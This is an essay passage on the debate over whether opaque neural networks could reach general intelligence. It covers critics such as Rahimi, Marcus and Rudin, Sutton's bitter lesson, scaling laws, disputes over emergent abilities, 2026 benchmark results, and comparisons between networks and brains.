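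The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Rahimi and Recht wanted controlled experiments on small systems, like those physicists do, and had not asked anyone to invent less or prove more theorems. They regarded "because it worked" as "a justification of last resort". In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that alchemical methods were important too, and that the real problem was teaching, because people like LeCun had built up intuitions over years of experiments while newcomers saw only magic. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes the remedies that he and several colleagues proposed in 2018, such as deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which matter. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had done something similar with the layers of their network in 2012.

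In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018), a teacher of cryptography conceded LeCun's point about practice but argued that, for anyone seeking understanding, it makes sense to start where theory already applies and extend it from there. He added that cryptography was also a kind of alchemy before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory. That comparison is less comforting than the one with the steam engine, because a cipher can work well for years and then fail completely when an enemy studies it, as image classifiers did.

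### Machines that came before their theories

LeCun was right that the lack of a theory is poor evidence against a machine. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot analysed them in 1824. His work led to thermodynamics, which, as Simon and colleagues point out, explained much more than engines. They expect something similar for neural networks and see a theory emerging, but in 2026 they still called our understanding of networks primitive.

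But LeCun's list contains only machines that worked. The alchemists also experimented before anyone had a theory, and they never made gold. Inventors spent centuries on perpetual-motion machines before thermodynamics explained why they had all failed. In 2017, someone who hoped to reach AGI with larger networks could have been in the same position as James Watt or the alchemists, and could not have learned which from the history of the steam engine.

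Theory can also set limits. Carnot's analysis implies that no engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides measured from absolute zero. For an engine working between 100 °C and 20 °C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. Watt could measure how good his engines were but, without this theory, could not have known how much better they might become. People who trained networks in the 2010s also could not say where the improvements would end.

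Several of the inventors also knew more than LeCun's list suggests. The Wright brothers measured the lift of about 200 model wings in a wind tunnel before they flew a powered aeroplane. Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves to test James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built one. The Wrights had no complete theory, but their wind tunnel tests were the kind of careful experiments that Rahimi and Recht were asking for.

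Steam engines are least helpful as a precedent on trust, because they worked but their boilers exploded. By the 1830s, explosions on steamboats had killed so many people that the United States government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst.

In a stranger case, Adrian Thompson used a program in 1996 to evolve an electronic circuit that could tell two tones apart. According to Nautilus, the circuit worked almost perfectly, although some of the components it needed were not connected to the rest. It relied on faint electrical interference between neighbouring parts. It failed when Thompson copied the design onto other components, or even changed the temperature. Testing it only on the original hardware at the original temperature would not have revealed this weakness.

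### Marcus on what deep learning lacked

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been criticising neural networks since the 1990s. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) he listed ten limits of deep learning, most of which concern what networks can do. For example, networks need far more examples than people do, have no natural way to handle nested structure such as clauses within clauses, and transfer poorly to new situations. One network that played the video game Breakout very well did badly after researchers moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, a change that would hardly trouble a human player.

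An older experiment by Marcus shows how this can happen. He trained networks to copy a binary number from their inputs to their outputs, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he tested them on an odd number such as 1111, they tended to output 1110. Because the last input was always 0 in training, backpropagation never changed its weights, while the last output unit learned to stay off. People who see the same examples conclude that the rule is to copy every digit. A network that used the same weights for every digit would also copy them all, but its builder would have put part of the rule into the design.

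Opacity is only one item on Marcus's list, and he was unsure how much it would matter. It may not matter if a network is reliable and works alone, but when the network is part of a larger system, engineers have to find out which part caused a mistake. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora had gone further in the 2016 Nautilus article, suggesting that without interpretability, networks might never learn efficiently which of many decisions had led to a failure. One of his examples was Go, although AlphaGo had just done well at the game by training a network to judge the position after every move.

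Marcus thought AGI would need deep learning together with other methods, including the symbolic ones that Fodor and Pylyshyn had defended. His critique mainly supports the doubt that networks will work, and supports it better than the complaint about opacity does, because it is based on particular failures. That also makes it easier to overturn. The failures were those of the networks of the time, and larger networks later overcame several of them.

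### Rudin on decisions about people

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts and hospitals should not rely on an opaque model when an understandable one works as well.

Nautilus describes a case from Pittsburgh that shows what worried people like her. Researchers there wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but another program produced readable rules, one of which classed patients with asthma as low risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia very dangerous, so the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that the records made them look low-risk. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in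 their weights. Testing them on new patients from the same hospital would not have revealed the problem, because the ones with asthma had also received intensive care.

Many researchers replied that they could add an explanation afterwards, for example by fitting a simple model to the network's answers or by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced it most. Rudin had objected in 2016 that there may be many explanations for what a complex model does, and asked whether people would just pick the one they wanted. In a 2019 paper, she argued that an explanation that always agreed with the network could replace it. If it agrees in only 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a defendant or patient cannot tell which group they are in.

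She also disputed the common belief that understandable models are less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret, though it is not a neural network, and it may use more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin and her colleagues found that a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. She reasoned that if many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

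Rudin's claim that interpretable models can match opaque ones is plausible for tables of facts, where each column already means something. Individual pixels have no such meaning, and nobody has matched a good image classifier with a short list of rules about them. Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of an image with parts of known examples, but how they judge similarity is still mostly opaque. Her argument is strongest for the decisions she was writing about, which affect individuals who may need to challenge the result. It is not a reason to doubt that an opaque network could be intelligent.

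### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of learning from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers had built too much of their own understanding into their machines. He saw the same pattern across seventy years of AI. Researchers build human knowledge into a program, and this helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress slows, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes their program. In chess, massive search won after decades of work on programs that captured how masters think. Speech recognition moved from rules about the vocal tract to statistics and then to deep learning. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features, as ImageNet had shown.

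The lesson is bitter because the researchers' knowledge was often correct but gave them no lasting advantage, since computing kept getting cheaper and human insight did not. Sutton concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. He also thought that the contents of minds are too complex to describe simply, so builders should give a machine the means to discover that complexity for itself.

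This resembles half of the mystical-complexity view, but Sutton relied on methods whose purpose and basic operation people understand. He did not expect intelligence to arise from just any large, complicated system. Results in Go support his view. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks soon replied that people were still contributing their insight, but in a different place. For convolution, for example, somebody had to notice that objects keep their identity when they move. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the convolutional network did far better on new images than the plain one, with slightly fewer weights, which gives some idea of how much this insight helps. Sutton mentions convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems keep. He could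 add that a plain network might catch up with enough data and computing power, but he does not say in his essay how much it would need.

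## What larger networks have achieved, 2020–2026

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a given amount of computing power improves language models, which are networks that predict text. Sutton's essay had not quantified this. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss on each token in the text is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. The test loss is the average loss per token on text that the model did not train on. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent would have a test loss of 2.30.

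Kaplan and colleagues mainly studied transformers, the design behind most later language models, in which components called attention heads set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When there was plenty of data, the loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (K/N)^0.076

Here N is the number of weights. K is about 8.8 × 10¹³, a figure that depends on how the text is divided into tokens and has no deeper meaning. A formula that predicts a network's error from its size, data or computing power is called a scaling law. Multiplying the number of weights by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a fall of about 16 per cent. At 1.5 billion weights the formula gives a loss of 2.30, and at 15 billion it gives 1.93. That is like raising the probability of the right token from 10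 to about 14 per cent.

The loss fell in a similar way with more data (exponent 0.095) and with more computing power, used as efficiently as possible (exponent 0.050). An exponent of 0.050 means that halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The loss of a network with six very wide layers was within 3 per cent of that of one with 48 narrower layers. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had needed trial and error to settle the number of layers in 2012, but the makers of language models could now choose it freely within wide limits.

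In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that people who trained networks had no right to expect success. A scaling law gives them a right to expect only a lower loss, and it doesn't explain why the loss falls. Simon and colleagues compare such laws with Kepler's and Boyle's, which scientists found by measurement before anyone could derive them, and still list predicting scaling laws as an open problem.

### The 2022 correction

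Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers mostly followed this approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the computing power, each should be about 3.2 times larger. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same computing power as Gopher. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations for N weights and D tokens, so a model a quarter of the size can be trained on about four times as much text with the same computing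 power. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored higher than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, it got 67.5 per cent right, over seven points more than Gopher.

Their formula has a separate term for each shortage:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can be certain which word comes next in a sentence such as "My sister's name is". The second term shrinks as the model gains weights, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Enlarging only the model leaves the third term unchanged, which is why much of Gopher's size was wasted. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must eventually flatten, but they saw no sign of this in their data, and their simple law lets the loss approach zero.

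Hoffmann and colleagues attribute Kaplan and colleagues' bad advice to the learning rate, which builders usually lower as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, so a model judged partway through had not yet benefited from the lower rate and looked worse than it could have been. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to another difference. Kaplan and colleagues left out the weights in the table that turns tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. In a model with two layers, each 128 units wide, that table holds about 6.4 million weights and everything else about 0.4 million, but in the largest model Kaplan and colleagues trained, the table holds only about 5 per cent of the total.

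Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, and this ratio became a common rule of thumb. Developers have since deliberately trained some models, such as Meta's Llama models, well past it. This takes more training compute than necessary to reach the same loss, but the resulting model is smaller and takes less compute to run. The Chinchilla correction is a reason for caution about larger extrapolations. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a scaling law a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because its slope can differ between settings.

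### What an average hides

Even a perfect prediction of the loss would leave out most of what people want to know about a model, such as whether it can add. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text is a digit that completes a sum. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on that token, and a model that can add has a loss near zero. Learning to add therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.00023, which is too little to notice.

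Researchers have tried to extend scaling laws from the loss to performance on particular tasks, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined models from two earlier studies and found no predictable law for most tasks. On some tasks larger models did worse, on some there was no trend, and on others the score suddenly jumped. Better measurement might remove some of these irregularities, according to the paper. A law that holds in one experimental set-up may also fail in another.

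Sudden jumps in ability as models grew attracted the most attention. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. In one example, models saw a few worked sums and then had to complete a new one. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, when they did much better. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion to improve similarly. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, models with about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, but those with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Writing out intermediate steps improved models' answers to mathematical problems only at about 100 billion weights.

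Another of their examples is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its makers suspected that its architecture or training task was to blame. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the same basic design but had 540 billion weights, and it beat chance. GPT-3 had failed because of its size rather than its design. But nobody could have said in advance that a larger model would succeed, or how much larger it had to be. Wei and colleagues also warned that the size needed for an ability is not fixed, since better data can bring it to smaller models.

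### Are the jumps real?

An ability that appears suddenly at a certain network size seems to fit the idea, which Hillis called seductive, that a network begins to think when it reaches a critical mass. But Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

Suppose that an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of a correct answer is p⁵:

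| Chance that a digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The last column shows that the model improves steadily from row to row, but most of the gain in correct answers comes at the end. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 20 questions, a model in the top row would probably get none right and seem unable to do the task.

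Schaeffer and his colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but set many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the claimed abilities came, they found that over 92 per cent of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple choice. They also produced sudden "abilities" in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

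Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They still thought strict scoring was only part of the explanation, partly because it does not explain why the intermediate steps suddenly improve.

Schaeffer's argument shows that smooth progress can lie behind a jump, but forecasters also need to know the right smooth measure beforehand and how to use it to predict the result that matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that researchers may recognise that measure only after they have seen the jump, and that people often care about the all-or-nothing score itself. An account number with four correct digits out of five is useless, for example, and so is a computer program that almost runs.

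Later experiments found jumps in performance that remained when the scoring measure changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeated the analysis on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, using the probability a model gives the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities. A model that gives each of four answers a probability of a quarter has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Under both measures, as under plain accuracy, performance began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain point.

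Chance can also affect whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models of the same size that differed only in their random starting weights. On some tasks, the models split into a group that could do the task and a group that could not, with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer.

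Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside such models to see what changes. They used Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They had ten models with different starting weights at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. Each successful model learned this abruptly, at a point in training that varied between models. Larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller ones never did.

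This could reconcile much of the evidence for smooth improvement with the evidence for sudden jumps. If every network acquires an ability suddenly but at a random moment, and larger networks tend to acquire it sooner, the average performance of many networks will rise smoothly with size. But someone who trains only one expensive model of each size will see a jump.

The change inside the network was also understandable. To continue the sequence, the model has to find where the current number occurred earlier and copy what came next. Just when the ability appeared, some attention heads had begun attending to the preceding token and others to the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues then took a copy of the model from before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from after it. This gave the earlier model most of the ability without further training.

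They saw the same thing in an artificial task related to Minsky and Papert's parity problem. The network was given 16 bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each the parity of three of the original bits, and it had to learn which three. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped, and each drop they examined came from learning the rule for one output bit. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right bits from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Averaged over many such sudden gains, the loss could still fall smoothly. The networks were small and the tasks simple, but the results are examples of emergence in Crick's scientific sense and do not support the mystical one.

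By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, accepts that the choice of score explains some sudden jumps in ability but not all. The review says it is still unsettled which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### How capable the systems had become by late 2026

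The tests in this dispute are now easy for the best systems, so evaluators have written harder ones. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on both whether the player finishes and how many moves it needs, because the foundation wants to measure how quickly a system learns something new.

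OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it on unpublished games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and at least 96.7 per cent on OpenAI's.

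OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made the case for such features in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The case has some merit, since customers can use the features too. But models should be compared under the same conditions, and many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent that Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made this mistake itself, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7 per cent for Astra against 7.8 for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

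ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and with OpenAI's features Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. This impressed the foundation, which had expected people to keep needing fewer moves. But it pointed out that the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The 62.7 per cent run cost about $26,000, while human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

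Results have kept rising since then. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from December, that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent, again with a harness adapted to its maker's features. The winning team in a separate competition for systems that run offline reportedly scored 72.56 per cent.

FrontierMath Tier 4 tests difficulty more than breadth. It is the hardest level of a collection of mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI maintains. When Epoch introduced the level in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the problems. OpenAI claims that Astra solves 98 per cent, or all but one of the current 43 problems. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch now considers the level saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best systems. The two percentages refer to different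 sets of problems, because Epoch replaced the original set in June 2026 in an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests them on tasks closer to ordinary work, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over the same tasks. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. In May 2026 METR gave "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are not long enough. A correction in March had also lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A system with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length,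 so it cannot do such work reliably.

### What this does to the doubt that networks will work

People can now build highly capable systems without understanding how they work. Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that networks perform a wide range of tasks better than people, but that no unified scientific framework explains why or how. This was already true of networks with a single skill, such as playing Go or classifying ImageNet images. Newer systems write programs, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, so success without understanding is no longer limited to narrow tasks.

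It is harder to say how much of this success came from size. A scaling law describes what happens when builders enlarge a network and change little else, but OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on several stages of training, including reinforcement learning. No one could have predicted from Kaplan's curve that a network would handle sixteen-hour tasks, because the curve predicts only slightly better guesses at the next token. People who expected larger networks to become generally capable had a measured trend only for the loss. They hoped that other abilities would improve too, and this happened more often than their critics expected.

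None of these results establishes that a network has reached general intelligence. Each test has a definite answer or goal that evaluators can check, as Go did. There is no such check for choosing a research question worth ten years of work or advising a friend about a divorce. Someone may still believe that the architecture lacks something essential for such work, though the Word in Context case shows that this conclusion can easily be premature.

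People who agree about Astra's results still disagree about whether to call it AGI. At its launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people will later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". If AGI means the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, Astra comes closer than any earlier system, but three tests cover too little of that work to show whether it qualifies.

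Forecasts differ by decades, partly for the same reason. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong records on other questions. The institute collected these answers in April and May, several months before Astra. It has said that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

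## Whether the brain's example carries over to artificial networks, 2017–2026

Benchmark results have not settled whether neural networks will reach general intelligence, so people on both sides still appeal to the brain. The brain's example supports artificial networks only if they can reproduce whatever makes the brain intelligent. Nobody has a full account of what that is, but researchers can now compare trained networks with brains by experiment.

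*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people learn almost all their mental abilities, and that their genes supply little more than the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a few simple circuits. This is nearly the opposite of what many evolutionary psychologists believe, which is that evolution gave people a large set of specialised mental programs, such as one for recognising faces. If the essay is right, AI developers who find a good general way of learning do not have to copy the brain's abilities one by one.

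The best evidence comes from brain areas that took on unusual functions. In a study from 2000, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the detectors typical of visual cortex and could process vision, though not quite as well as normal visual cortex. Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and they process these sounds largely in "visual" areas. The human genome also holds too little information to specify the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit.

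This is good evidence that the same piece of cortex can learn different tasks, but it does not show that gradient descent can learn them too. The essay concedes that there is little consensus on how the brain does anything equivalent to gradient descent. A short specification can also matter a great deal. Convolution takes only a few lines of code, but it makes networks much better at classifying new images.

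### How well language models predict brain activity

If brains and trained networks process language in similar ways, activity in one should help to predict activity in the other. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested this with 43 language models and three sets of recordings from people who were reading or listening. Two sets came from brain scanners and one from electrodes on the surface of the brain. For each model they took these steps:

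1. Give the model the same text as the people, and record the activity of its units.
2. Using part of the text, find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best matches the response at each place in the brain.
3. Use the same weights to predict the brain's responses to the rest of the text, and correlate the predictions with the measurements.
4. Divide this correlation by the highest one that the noise in the recordings would allow, called the noise ceiling.

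The best model overall, GPT2-xl, came close to 100 per cent of the ceiling on two of the sets. On the third, in which people listened to five-minute stories, it reached 32 per cent. Earlier models had typically accounted for at most 30 to 50 per cent of the predictable signal.

A score of nearly 100 per cent means only that the model came close to the ceiling, and the ceilings were low. For the two sets of recordings that GPT2-xl predicted best, they were correlations of 0.32 and 0.17. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10), and one of 0.17 for about 3 per cent. For the stories the ceiling was 0.20, so GPT2-xl's correlation was only about 0.06. The model may well capture most of what these recordings can reliably show about language, but they show little, and their noise could hide large differences between brain and model.

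Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), and no other language task showed such a link. Schrimpf and his colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes instead that a network has to discover generally useful features of language to predict words well, and that a brain could rely on the same features without predicting anything.

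Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, also scored well above chance. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that architecture contributes to the likeness. But the result is also a reason to distrust the score, because a long sentence might both raise activity in a reader's brain and change the activity of an untrained network. One would then help to predict the other even though they shared no procedure. A high brain score is better evidence of likeness than giving the same answers, but it is far from enough to establish what Berkeley called strong equivalence.

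*Brain-AI convergence*, a review comparing brains with artificial networks, uses the networks as evidence about how children learn to speak. Linguists long believed that the core of language must be innate, but the review cites computational work in which systems learned abilities from experience that people had thought impossible to learn. This work bears on whether training can find suitable weights, but it does not show that children learn in the same way, since they manage with far less text.

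### Neurons, data and energy

Artificial units are crude copies of neurons. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how crude by training networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. A network needed seven layers to accurately reproduce the model's output from the same incoming signals. *In the Spotlight*, a page from ELSC, the Jerusalem research centre where they worked, equates one cortical neuron to about 600 to 900 artificial units.

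Human neurons seem to be harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applied the same method to models of both. Networks with 128 units per layer copied the human cell less accurately than the rat cell at every depth. The study attributes this to the human cell's larger and more branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, and to synapses whose response rises more steeply.

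If each of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons needed 600 units, an imitation of the whole brain would need 60 trillion. The true number is probably lower, because most neurons are smaller and simpler than these cells. The imitation of the single cell succeeded with ordinary artificial units, which supports the claim that artificial networks can do what neurons do. But the experiment also suggests that a faithful copy of the brain would take a great deal of computation. Nobody yet knows how much of a neuron's complexity the brain uses, so a faithful copy may not be necessary. In Hillis's fluid example, particles far simpler than real molecules still formed whirlpools.

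The difference in data is easier to estimate. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for twenty years would take in 365 million words. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 times as much even at two tokens per word. The comparison is not entirely fair, because children also see, touch and experiment, and they inherit whatever knowledge evolution has built into the genome. But if the genome supplies as little as the universal learning view implies, inheritance can't explain much of the gap, and the brain must have a better way of learning than gradient descent on text.

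Energy use differs too. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations. If its chips performed a trillion operations per joule, a generous assumption for the time, they used over 160 megawatt-hours, more than 45 times as much as the brain. But a company can copy a trained network as often as it likes, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. The two gaps suggest that the brain solves the problem in a way that builders have not yet found, though they don't show that training a network will fail.

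### A chip that the methods of neuroscience could not explain

To find out how the brain learns, researchers would need methods that can uncover how a complicated system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the usual methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record every transistor and remove any of them. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour.

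An engineering student can explain how such a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for example) and moves on to the next. The part that adds is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to this explanation.

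| Method | Result on the chip | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and the other 385 stopped only one or two | Transistors do simple jobs such as part of an addition, so there is no "Donkey Kong transistor" |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | The five examples shown had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness |
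| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Several correct links between regions | In Pitfall it missed an obvious influence of one region on another |
| Summarise all the activity with six signals | Some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory | This gave little insight into how the chip processes information |

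Each result would have looked respectable in a study of the brain, but none led to the student's explanation, even though the data were complete. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly, because a brain differs from a processor in many ways. They also recorded the chip only while the games were starting up. They might have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

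The study is also a warning about brain scores, since a link between two sets of activity may reveal nothing about how either system works. But it shows that a system can be understandable even when one set of methods fails to explain it. The complete wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip perfectly, even though the analyses did not explain it. This lends some support to the idea of copying a brain part by part without a theory, though a builder would also need to know how each neuron responds, which is far more complicated than how a transistor behaves.

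### Brains are opaque too

Some people argue that opacity cannot count against neural networks, since nobody can explain in detail how a brain thinks either. Schoeman's philosophy thesis, *Epistemic Opacity* (2024), defends a version of this argument. It compares brains and networks at Marr's three levels and finds similarities at each. Both have many simple units with weighted connections, turn inputs into outputs through patterns of activity, and are good at vision and language. The thesis concludes that we should expect a system that works like a brain to be opaque, so its opacity is not a defect.

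Schoeman calls opacity an emergent property, meaning partly that scientists struggle to explain it satisfactorily and partly that it is more than the sum of what the units do. But opacity is largely a difficulty in explaining, so it meets the first part of this definition almost automatically. It is also a poor sign of likeness to a brain, since the Game of Life can be hard to predict too. Schoeman also cites the East Gate Centre, a building with a ventilation system modelled on termite mounds. Its designers could leave out the termites because they understood how air moves through a building, but people who build neural networks know much less about which features of the brain they can leave out.

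Brains are intelligent even though people don't understand their own brains, so a system does not have to be understandable to be intelligent. This removes one reason to doubt that neural networks will work, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular opaque network will become intelligent.

If a network is as opaque as a brain, it makes matters worse for someone who wants to explain the mind, because a psychologist who uses it as a model of reading then has two things to explain. McCloskey's sealed box that reads aloud would not become a better theory of reading just because the reader's brain is opaque too.

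The argument also gives little reason to trust a network. A hospital that cannot inspect a surgeon's neurons can still check years of training and operations, ask the surgeon to justify a decision, and hold the surgeon responsible for a mistake. People also share enough biology and experience to guess at each other's mistakes, but they have much less basis for guessing at a network's, as the photographs with invisible changes showed.

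### Do current networks lack something essential?

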